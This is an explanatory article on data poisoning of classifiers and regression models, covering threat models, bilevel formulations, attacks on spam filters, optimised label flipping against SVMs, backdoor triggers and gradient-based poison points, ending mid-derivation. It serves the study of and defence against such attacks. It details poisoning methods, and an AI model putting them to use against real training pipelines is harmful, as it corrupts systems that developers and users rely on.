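# Data poisoning of classifiers and regression models: label flipping, backdoor triggers and loss of accuracy

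## What is data poisoning, and how is its effect measured?

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the model trained on them serves an attacker. Researchers have demonstrated it against spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and models of medical and financial data. It is possible because a model learns its rules from examples, so whoever supplies the examples has some control over the rules.

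In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the developer wants the model to give. In classification, the label is one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate" for a filter whose inputs are emails. In regression, it is a number on a continuous scale, such as a price. The model's parameters are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. The developer then evaluates the finished model on test data, examples that were not used in training.

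A classifier's inputs can be pictured as points in a space. The decision boundary is the line or surface at which the model's answer switches from one class to another. Training places this boundary according to where the labelled points lie, so an attacker who adds, shifts or relabels points can move it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the possible goals with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, the poisoned data shifts the whole decision boundary, so the classifier mislabels many ordinary stop signs. A targeted attack barely moves the boundary except around one stop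 sign that the attacker has picked. With a backdoor, the classifier handles ordinary signs correctly but reads any stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carries the trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker.

A targeted attacker usually has to choose the victim input before training, while a backdoor attacker can choose it later but must then add the trigger to it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to classify attacks, separating those that alter only training data from those that alter both training and test inputs.

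Studies of poisoning differ in how much they let the attacker know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. This is rarely realistic, but it gives a worst case for testing defences. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and can at most send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Much of the literature uses an attacker between these extremes, who gathers surrogate data that resemble the victim's, trains a surrogate model on them, designs the poison against that model and hopes that it also works on the real one. Cinà and colleagues class this as a black-box attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call it gray-box in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A result described as "black-box" may therefore depend on the attacker knowing a good deal.

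The attacker's capability may include adding examples, altering existing inputs or replacing labels. Label flipping replaces the correct labels of some examples and leaves the inputs untouched. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label a human would give it. This restriction is often realistic. Vassilev and colleagues point out that anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis platform, but its label then comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. Capability also includes how much of the training set the attacker can poison, and assumptions about this amount can be generous. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount.

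Some attackers control the whole training process, for instance when a customer outsources it to them. An indiscriminate attack is then pointless because the customer would check the model's accuracy and reject the model, but a model with a backdoor can pass that check.

Data poisoning tampers with the data a model learns from, while evasion and privacy attacks target a finished model. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model trained on clean data gets it wrong. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries the model to extract information about its training data or parameters. A backdoor also involves altering an input at the time of use, but the alteration works only because of earlier tampering during training. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly and may not need to touch the data.

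### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower it, so routine monitoring of such metrics usually reveals the attack, as Vassilev and colleagues note. A backdoor needs another measure, the attack success rate. The tester adds the trigger to test inputs from every class except the attacker's target class, and measures the share that the model assigns to the target class. The tester leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class because assigning them to it is correct.

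For regression the usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE). With m test examples, true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

MSE = (1/m) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones.

The size of an attack also has two common measures. The poison count, n, is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is their share of the whole training set. The fraction is n/N if the attacker alters n examples in a set of N, and n/(N + n) if the attacker adds n examples to N clean ones. One hundred altered examples are 10% of a set of 1,000 but 0.01% of a set of a million. An attacker who has to write each example by hand cares about the count, while many experiments and proofs use the fraction.

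### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker with a limited number of examples wants those that will leave the worst model once the victim has trained on them. Cinà and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraint is another one:

maximise over δ ∈ Δ:  L(V, M, θ\*)

subject to:  θ\* ∈ arg min over θ of ℒ(D ∪ Dₚ(δ), M, θ)

The lower line describes the victim's training. D is the set of clean training examples, Dₚ is the set of n examples the attacker controls, δ represents the changes the attacker makes to them, and Dₚ(δ) is the altered set. The sign ∪ combines D and Dₚ(δ) into one set. M is the type of model, θ represents its parameters, and ℒ is the training loss, which usually includes a penalty on extreme parameter values. "Arg min" denotes the parameter values that minimize this loss, and θ\* is the one of these that training reaches.

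The upper line describes the attacker. V is a set of clean validation examples that stand in for the test data, which the attacker cannot see, and L is the model's loss on them. Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter each pixel by at most a small amount.

As a simple example of the two levels, suppose a model predicts the same price for every house and is trained to minimise squared error, so its prediction is the average of the training prices. Nine genuine sales average $200,000, and the attacker may add one false sale at any price δ between zero and $1,000,000. Training then gives θ\* = (9 × 200,000 + δ)/10, which is $180,000 for the lowest permitted δ and $280,000 for the highest. The attacker uses this lower-level result to choose δ = $1,000,000. If prices in the clean data also average $200,000, the MSE on that data rises by 80,000², compared with 20,000² for a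 false sale at zero.

The prediction in this example moves by the poison fraction times $800,000. The harm therefore depends only on the fraction of false sales, not on their number. One false sale among ten does as much harm as 100 among 1,000, while one among 1,000 shifts the prediction by only $800. Other models may not behave like an average, so one has to find out for each kind of attack whether the fraction or the count determines the harm.

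Such a shortcut rarely works for realistic models. The attacker has to retrain the model to test each candidate δ, and the two levels conflict because the victim minimises error on roughly the same kind of data on which the attacker maximises it. According to Goldblum and colleagues, early attacks on classical models required solving the lower problem exactly. Attackers have to approximate the solution for neural networks.

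The same template covers the other goals. For a targeted attack, Goldblum and colleagues replace the upper line with the loss on one chosen input, measured against the wrong label the attacker wants, and minimise it. Cinà and colleagues also keep the loss on V low, so that accuracy stays normal. Their backdoor version replaces the chosen targets with inputs that carry the trigger. An attacker can also skip the upper problem and flip labels at random, which takes less computation but is generally weaker than choosing carefully which labels to flip.

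### Spam filters

The early history of poisoning is largely about email. A Bayesian spam filter scores each word by how often it has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a message. Several people published attacks on such filters in 2004, mostly evasion attacks in the sense above. Wittel and Wu, for example, padded spam with common words to get it past a filter without altering the filter's training. Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University came closer to poisoning that year. They added common English words to spam used for both training and testing, and the filter's precision (the share of flagged messages that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer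 worms.

The clearest early demonstration came in 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker could write an email's body but not choose its header, and that the victim would always train the filter on the attack emails labeled as spam. The attacker wanted the filter to discard legitimate mail until the user stopped using it.

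SpamBayes gives a word the raw score s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. In an invented example, a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and none of 5,000 spam emails, so its score is 0. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails that all contain the word, s rises to about 2%, h stays at 0.4%, and the score rises to 0.83. Most words are rare, so a hundred emails are enough to outweigh the unpoisoned data about them, and the same emails can raise the scores of many words at once because a single email can contain an entire dictionary.

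Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones, a poison fraction of 1%. When the attack used 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups, it made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage, probably because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real correspondence.

They also ran a targeted attack, meant to keep a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, from reaching its recipient. The attacker sends spam containing words the email is likely to include. They tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen target emails with an inbox of 5,000, adding 300 attack emails and varying how many of each target's words the attacker guessed. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

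The 1% figure counts messages, and Nelson and colleagues note that the attacker's share of the text was much larger. In the Usenet version of the attack, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset, so the attacker had supplied some 86% of the text from which the filter learned. A poison fraction is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it counts messages or words.

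### Flipped labels and a white square

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared an indiscriminate attack with a backdoor. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), two standard sets of small greyscale images with ten classes each. From each set they took 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained three classical models: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both separate classes with flat boundaries, and a random forest, which combines the decisions of 100 decision trees.

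The label-flipping attack gave a random wrong label to 5, 10 or 20% of the training images, chosen at random. The backdoor attack, at the same three rates, stamped a 3 × 3 pixel white square into the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images from classes other than 0 and relabelled them as class 0. The results at 20% poisoning, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
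|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100.00 |

Label flipping lowered the accuracy of the linear models by five to seven percentage points and that of the random forest by less than one. The forest probably held up because the flips were random. When 20% of labels are flipped at random across nine wrong classes, each wrong class receives only about 2% of the labels in any group of similar images, while the correct class keeps 80%. A model that in effect takes a majority vote among similar images will still mostly predict the right class. An attacker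 who concentrated the flips would do more damage, and Khan and Abusaqer warn against reading the result as general robustness.

The backdoor worked on every model at every poisoning rate, with success rates between 96.67% and 100%. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the baseline, and the largest loss was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST. With 5% poison, logistic regression on MNIST classified one more clean test image correctly than the model trained on clean data, but it also assigned 98.56% of the stamped images to class 0. The random forest was the most accurate model and the least affected by flipped labels, yet the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in five of its six poisoned versions.

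The experiment used a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images the sampling error on an accuracy figure is about half a point to one point. The linear models' losses are much larger than that, but the random forest's are not. On Fashion-MNIST, its loss from flipped labels shrank from 0.7 to 0.2 points as the poison rose from 5 to 20%, presumably because of noise. All three models are small and simple by current standards. Khan and Abusaqer also did not test any rate below 5%, which for label flipping already means 400 of the 8,000 images. The backdoor was already close to its maximum effect at 5%, so their data cannot show how little poison would have been enough.

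## How much harm do wrong labels do?

Wrong labels do little harm when they are random, but much more when an attacker chooses which labels to change. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random, linear models lost only a few points of accuracy. Researchers who chose which labels to flip have reduced the accuracy of other simple classifiers to that of random guessing by changing 20% of the labels or fewer.

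### Random flips in the two-class case

Let p be the probability that an input with certain features truly belongs to class 1. If class 1 is spam and nine in ten emails with a particular mix of words are spam, then p = 0.9 for those emails. The ideal classifier, which has the lowest possible error, predicts class 1 wherever p is above ½, so its decision boundary lies where p = ½.

Suppose an attacker flips each training label with probability h, whatever its class. An input then carries the label 1 either because it belongs to class 1 and the attacker left it alone, or because it belongs to class 0 and the attacker flipped it. The observed probability of label 1 is therefore

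(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p

Subtracting ½ from the right-hand side gives (1 − 2h)(p − ½). As long as h is below one half, this has the same sign as p − ½, so the observed probability crosses one half exactly where p does and the ideal boundary does not move. With h = 0.2, an input with p = 0.9 has an observed probability of 0.74, and one with p = 0.6 has 0.56. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would be less confident but would make the same decisions. The labels carry no information only when h = ½.

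The result depends on the flips being symmetric. Suppose instead that the attacker flips only positives (examples of class 1), at rate r. The observed probability is then (1 − r)p, which reaches one half at

p = 1/(2(1 − r))

For r = 0.3 the threshold is 0.714, so a spam filter trained on such data would let through any message that is less than 71.4% likely to be spam. If the classes are equally common, the attacker has corrupted only 15% of all labels, whereas symmetric flips of 40% would not have moved the boundary. At r = ½ the threshold reaches 1, and the ideal classifier no longer assigns anything to class 1.

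An attacker who can pick individual examples can do more than shift a threshold. In a region of inputs where p is above one half, the attacker has to flip a share p − ½ of the labels to change the ideal classifier's prediction. The error in the region then rises from 1 − p to p, an increase of 2p − 1, or twice the share flipped. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any function, well-placed flips on 20% of the labels can therefore raise the error by as much as 40 percentage points, while symmetric random flips on 20% add none.

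### What finite samples add

Real training sets are finite, so by chance the wrong labels in a small region can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose every input in a region belongs to class 1, and the model predicts the majority training label there. At h = 0.2, it gets the region wrong 20% of the time if the region contains one training example, 5.8% of the time with five, and 0.04% of the time with 25. The model needs more data near the boundary, because the flips shrink the gap between p and ½ to 1 − 2h times its original size. Detecting a given gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many examples as it would with correct labels, which is 2.8 times as many at h = 0.2 and 25 times at h = 0.4.

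The damage from random flips therefore depends on how many examples each prediction in effect averages over. A model that copies the label of the most similar training example will copy wrong labels at the full rate at which they occur in the data. The linear models in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment had nearly 8,000 weights (one per pixel for each of ten classes, with 784 pixels per image) to fit to 8,000 images, which may have been enough to let them partly fit individual wrong labels.

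A random forest averages over many trees. In the standard version, each tree trains on examples drawn at random with replacement, so a given wrong label reaches only about 63% of the trees. Each tree also chooses its splits from random subsets of the features, so the mislabelled example is grouped with different examples in different trees. A single deep tree may give a test input the wrong label, but most of the other trees will outvote it. This is consistent with the small losses that Khan and Abusaqer measured, though their accuracy figures cannot confirm that averaging is the reason. Boosted ensembles lack this protection because each new tree concentrates on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, which include the mislabelled ones.

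### Choosing the flips: the 2012 attack on SVMs

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov made an early attempt to find the most harmful labels to flip. Their method generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that raised the test error most. It favoured examples that an SVM trained on the correct labels classified confidently, and chose flips in both classes that would tilt the boundary in the same direction.

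A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, replaced this trial and error with an optimisation method. Labels in their setting are −1 and +1. The SVM gives an input x a score f(x) and predicts its sign. Training minimises γ times the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the complexity of f, where γ sets the balance between the two and the hinge loss on an example is

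max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

The hinge loss is zero when an example lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin. Inside that margin, it grows steadily as the example moves towards the boundary, and it keeps growing as the example moves further into the wrong side.

The attacker sets zᵢ = 1 to flip label i and zᵢ = 0 to leave it. Each flip has a cost cᵢ, and the total Σ cᵢzᵢ may not exceed a budget C. In the experiments every cᵢ is 1, so C is the maximum number of flips. The attacker looks for the flips that maximise the test loss of the SVM the victim will train on the resulting labels. This is a bilevel problem of the kind described in the previous section.

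To be certain of finding the most harmful set of label flips, an attacker would have to retrain the SVM for every possible set, and 20 labels can be chosen from 300 in more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried the exhaustive search and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing the flips one at a time against the current classifier takes much less computation, but they argue that it does not work because any single flip may change the classifier and therefore how much harm the other flips do.

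They solved an easier problem instead. Let S be the original training set, S′ the same set with some labels flipped, and f_S and f_S′ the SVMs trained on each. The attacker looks for the S′ that minimises

g(S′, f_S′) − g(S′, f_S)

where g(B, f) is γ times the total hinge loss of f on the set B, plus the complexity penalty of f. To make the second term large, the attacker picks labels that look badly wrong to the clean SVM. The first term has to be small, so these labels must also be ones that a fairly simple new boundary can fit. Scattered wrong labels fail this second condition, because no simple boundary fits them and the victim's training mostly ignores them. The victim also minimises the first term, so attacker and victim no longer pull in opposite directions and the two levels collapse into one minimisation.

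For N training examples, the algorithm makes a list of 2N entries in which each example appears once with its original label and once with the flipped one. A variable qᵢ records whether entry i belongs to S′, and the two copies of an example must have values of q that add up to 1. The hinge loss of entry i is ξᵢ under the clean SVM, computed once, and εᵢ under the new one. For an SVM with weights w, the problem becomes

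minimise γ · Σ qᵢ(εᵢ − ξᵢ) + ½‖w‖²

over the choice of q and the new SVM, subject to the budget. Problems with such yes-or-no variables are generally intractable, so Xiao, Xiao and Eckert let each qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and alternated between two steps:

- With q fixed, find the best SVM. This is a quadratic programme, and amounts to ordinary SVM training with weighted examples.
- With the SVM fixed, find the best q. This is a linear programme, which spends the budget on the flips with the largest gain.

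Neither step can raise the objective. The procedure usually converged after 5 to 10 rounds, and the attacker then flipped the labels with the largest values of q until the budget ran out. This took about three seconds with 300 training examples.

The first round starts with every εᵢ at zero, so the gain from a flip depends only on the clean SVM. Flipping the label of a correctly classified example with a score of 3 would raise its loss from 0 to 4, while flipping one with a score of 0.2 would raise it only from 0.8 to 1.2. The first round therefore picks the examples furthest from the boundary, and later rounds revise that choice to account for the victim's retraining. This alternation can settle on a suboptimal solution, so the measured damage is a lower bound on what the best flips could do.

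### Results on synthetic and real data

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested the attack on two artificial datasets with two features each, one with a straight boundary between the classes and the other with a parabolic one. They trained on 100 points, flipped 20 of the labels and measured the error on 800 test points. They compared the optimised flips with random ones and with flips of the points nearest to or furthest from the boundary. They used both a linear SVM and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how close examples are to each other and lets the SVM draw curved boundaries. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

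| Data and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary, linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight boundary, RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabolic boundary, linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabolic boundary, RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels raised the error by 0.1 to 5.3 points. Optimised flips raised it by 20 to 36 points, and the largest increase was not far below the 40-point limit from the ideal-classifier argument.

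Next they took ten public datasets, drew training sets with equal numbers from each class, and flipped labels until the SVM's error on balanced test data reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of labels they had to flip with 200 training examples, averaged over 60 repetitions.

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest | Linear: optimised | RBF: random | RBF: furthest | RBF: optimised |
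|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| connect-4 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| gisette | 47.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
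| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |

For the linear SVM, random flipping had to change 37 to 47% of the labels, close to the 50% at which it destroys all information, according to the derivation above. Flipping the labels nearest to the boundary took even more, over half of all labels on every dataset. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that their optimised method needed the fewest flips with both kernels, but their figures support this only for the RBF kernel. With the linear kernel, flipping the labels furthest from the boundary took fewer flips than their method on four datasets and as many on a fifth, and on dna even random flipping took fewer.

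With the RBF kernel, the optimised attack needed to flip less than 10% of the labels on five of the ten datasets. The lowest figures are not due to the attack alone, however. On covtype, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to reduce the SVM to guessing, so it must have been fragile to begin with. With an RBF kernel, each prediction can depend mainly on nearby training examples, and a training set of 200 has few of them near any given point. Using the same γ for every dataset probably made the problem worse. As the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, the share of random flips needed rose from 2.5% to 11.6% on covtype and also rose on the other nine datasets, as one would expect if the damage came from small samples.

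For both SVMs, the attacker had to flip more labels as the training set grew. With the linear SVM, the fraction needed stayed roughly the same. On the acoustic data it was 17.1, 17.3 and 17.4% for 100, 200 and 300 examples, or about 17, 35 and 52 labels. With the RBF kernel, the fraction also rose, so the number of flips needed grew faster than the training set.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with better-tuned SVMs in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a journal article from the mid-2010s that was posted online later. They drew 500 examples from each of five public datasets and chose the SVM settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from training. They improved the two earlier attacks and added two more. One lets labels take values between −1 and +1 and gradually adjusts them in the direction that raises the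 error. The other builds groups of flips that do more damage together than separately.

With 20% of the labels flipped, these four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while random, nearest and furthest flips barely reached 30%. Tuning therefore did not remove the problem, although the attacker needed more flips than the lowest 2012 figures suggest. The attack that builds groups was often the strongest but took much longer to compute. Flipping the furthest points again worked well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF SVMs.

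They also found that an RBF kernel could increase the harm from flipped labels. Earlier work had recommended bounded kernels like it because they limit how far an extreme input can shift the boundary. Label flipping changes no inputs, so this limit does not help, and a curved boundary is easier to distort. On artificial data with a parabolic boundary, flipping 10% of the labels raised the RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

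Defences built for random noise may not work against optimised label flips. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed making SVMs more robust to wrong labels by correcting the kernel. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked an SVM with this correction, it resisted random flips, but optimised flips still badly reduced its accuracy. Most of the encouraging results in learning theory are also limited to random noise or rely on strong assumptions about the data, and many proofs show that learning under worst-case noise is computationally hard.

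All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm exactly. Researchers have since relaxed this assumption. According to *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Zhao and colleagues extended label flipping in 2017 to attacks that transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect.

### Deep networks

A deep neural network has so many parameters that it can fit almost any set of labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on entirely random labels. The networks reached zero training error but learned nothing useful for test data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes from this that deep networks do not inherently distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones and are therefore highly susceptible to label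 flipping.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment. When every label is random, there is no pattern to find, so the result shows what a network can memorise, not how it performs when most labels are right. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested something closer to the second case in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) by diluting each correctly labelled training image with many randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, test accuracy stayed above 90% even with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one.

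This is less surprising given how random flips are distributed. If 100 random labels fall evenly on ten classes, each class gets ten, and the clean example gives the correct class an eleventh. The correct class then has 10.9% of the labels and every other class 9.9%, and with enough data a network can learn that difference. However, Rolnick and colleagues found that the training set had to be considerably larger as the dilution increased. The two papers are compatible, since a network may be able to memorise random labels and still learn the common pattern when there is one. Neither provides much evidence about an attacker who places the flips deliberately.

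El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied such an attacker in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. In their setting, several computers contribute examples to each round of training, and a server averages the resulting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. One contributor is malicious. It can flip a limited number of labels on its own examples, but it cannot change inputs or add examples.

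The attacker tries to make the poisoned gradient point as far away as possible from the honest one. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derived the best flips for softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes. There, an example x contributes (pⱼ − Tⱼ)·x to the gradient for class j, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives that class and Tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Write Δⱼ for the honest gradient for class j. Changing the label from y to c then changes the alignment between the two gradients in proportion to

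Δ_y·x − Δ_c·x

For each example, the attacker picks the class c that makes this effect most negative. The attacker then ranks the examples by the size of the effect and flips as many labels from the top of the list as the budget allows. This is provably the best choice for a single round because the effects are additive. The proof does not cover multiple rounds, where the interactions that made the SVM problem hard return.

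They report that these flips did substantially more damage than the same number of random ones, and that altering 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. The advantage over random flips also appeared with multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, although the derivation does not cover them. For the same total number of flips, attackers did more harm when they had access to a larger part of the data than when they could flip more of the labels in a smaller part. This makes sense because an attacker who can flip 10% of the labels in half the data has five times as many examples to choose from as one who can flip 50% of the labels in a tenth of the data.

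The attacker in this study is unusually powerful because it can read the model's parameters in every round and choose new flips each time. Someone who poisons a stored dataset must choose all the flips before training starts, so the 5% figure does not carry over directly to ordinary training on a fixed dataset.

Ranking also works when the attacker cares about only one prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers a case where each training label adds a fixed amount to the scores of a test input. Moving a label from the winning class to the runner-up can narrow the gap twice as much as changing only one of the scores, because it lowers one and raises the other. Adding up the effects of the flips, largest first, until the prediction changes gives the smallest number of flips an attacker needs, so the prediction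 is guaranteed to withstand any attacker who can make fewer.

The lowest recent figure comes from an attack on a single class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports on a classifier of vehicle sounds in which trucks make up about 3% of the data. After 48 truck labels (0.5% of the training set) were changed to "car", the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 100%). Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. An attack that affects only one class cannot lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, so misclassifying every truck would lower it by at most about three points.

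The 0.5% figure understates the attack. It implies a training set of about 9,600 examples, including some 290 trucks, so the attacker relabelled roughly one truck in six. Even so, the effect is larger than the one-sided formula predicts. At r = 1/6 the ideal threshold moves only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the model should miss only the trucks it was unsure about, not nearly all of them. The unchanged accuracy is also odd, because missing 96% of trucks should have lowered it by almost three points if the clean model recognised them well. Perhaps the clean model already missed many trucks, or gains on other classes made up the difference. In either case, measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed the attack.

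## How can a few crafted examples lower a classifier's accuracy?

An attacker who can alter inputs as well as labels does more damage per example than one who only flips labels. The attacker usually starts from a mislabelled example and changes its input step by step, each time in the direction that most raises the retrained model's error. Against a simple model with 100 training examples, one such example can raise the error rate by ten percentage points or more. Neural networks trained on full datasets have proved harder to harm, though partly because the attacks tried against them were weak.

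### Moving one point: the 2012 attack on SVMs

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added a single example to an SVM's training set. They copied an example of one class and gave it the other class's label, for instance labelling a handwritten 7 as a 1. They then kept the label fixed and searched for the input, x_c, that would most raise the SVM's hinge loss on a validation set.

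To choose each change, the attacker has to predict how the SVM will respond to it. A trained SVM scores an input x by a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σ αⱼ yⱼ K(xⱼ, x) + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the constant b and the weights αⱼ, which lie between zero and γ. The constant γ balances the hinge loss against the complexity of f. An example well on the correct side of the boundary has a weight of zero, so it has no effect on f. An example inside the margin or on the wrong side has the full weight γ. Only examples on the edge of the margin have weights in between.

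Suppose the attacker moves x_c by a tiny amount, small enough that no example enters or leaves the edge of the margin. The weights at zero and γ then stay where they are. The examples on the edge must keep exactly the same score, so their weights and b have to change by just enough to offset the moved point. For each example i on the edge, this means

Σ yⱼ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) · dαⱼ + db + α_c y_c · dK(x_c, xᵢ) = 0

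where the sum runs over the examples on the edge, and α_c and y_c are the weight and label of the attack point. Training also keeps Σ αⱼyⱼ at zero, which supplies one more equation. There are now as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve for the new weights without retraining. Putting them back into f gives the change in every validation score, and from that the gradient of the validation loss with respect to x_c.

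The attack repeats three steps:

- Compute the gradient for the current position of x_c.
- Move x_c a small, fixed distance along it.
- Update the SVM's solution, and stop once the validation loss no longer rises noticeably.

The steps have to be small because the prediction fails as soon as an example enters or leaves the edge of the margin. The gradient is also proportional to α_c, so if the attack point moves to where the SVM already predicts its false label, α_c falls to zero and the attack stops making progress.

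The validation loss can have several peaks, so the attack may stop at one that is not the highest. With a linear kernel the loss has no upper limit, so Biggio and colleagues restricted how far the attack point could move. In a test with two features and 25 training points per class, the attack on the linear SVM ended in a corner of the permitted area, while the attack on the SVM with an RBF kernel stopped at a peak inside it.

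They then attacked linear SVMs that distinguish two MNIST digits: 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, the attacker had 500 validation images, and the test set had about 2,000 images per digit. In their example runs, adding one optimised image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an ordinary mislabelled image, which raised the error much less than the optimised version did. The optimised images had begun to look like the digits they were falsely labelled as. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened towards a 1, and the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8.

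These were individual runs. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned points, but it varied a lot between sets.

Biggio and colleagues' attacker also knew every training example, which the calculation requires because its equations contain the examples on the edge of the margin. An attacker with surrogate data would predict the response of a slightly different SVM, so the published figures are closer to a worst case. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could set the added point's label, which they acknowledge as a practical limitation.

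### The general formula

The SVM calculation is an instance of implicit differentiation, which finds how the solution of an equation changes when one of its terms does. It applies to any model with a smooth loss that the victim trains to a minimum. At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss ℒ with respect to the parameters is zero:

∇θ ℒ(x_c, θ\*) = 0

This must still hold after the attacker moves x_c and the victim retrains. Differentiating both sides with respect to x_c gives

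J + H · (dθ\*/dx_c) = 0, so dθ\*/dx_c = −H⁻¹J

The validation loss L depends on x_c only through the parameters. By the chain rule,

dL/dx_c = −vᵀ H⁻¹ J

The three factors have separate meanings:

- v is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters. It is the direction in which the attacker would like to push the model.
- J is the mixed derivative of the training loss, taken once with respect to x_c and once with respect to the parameters. It measures how much moving the poisoned example changes the push it exerts on each parameter.
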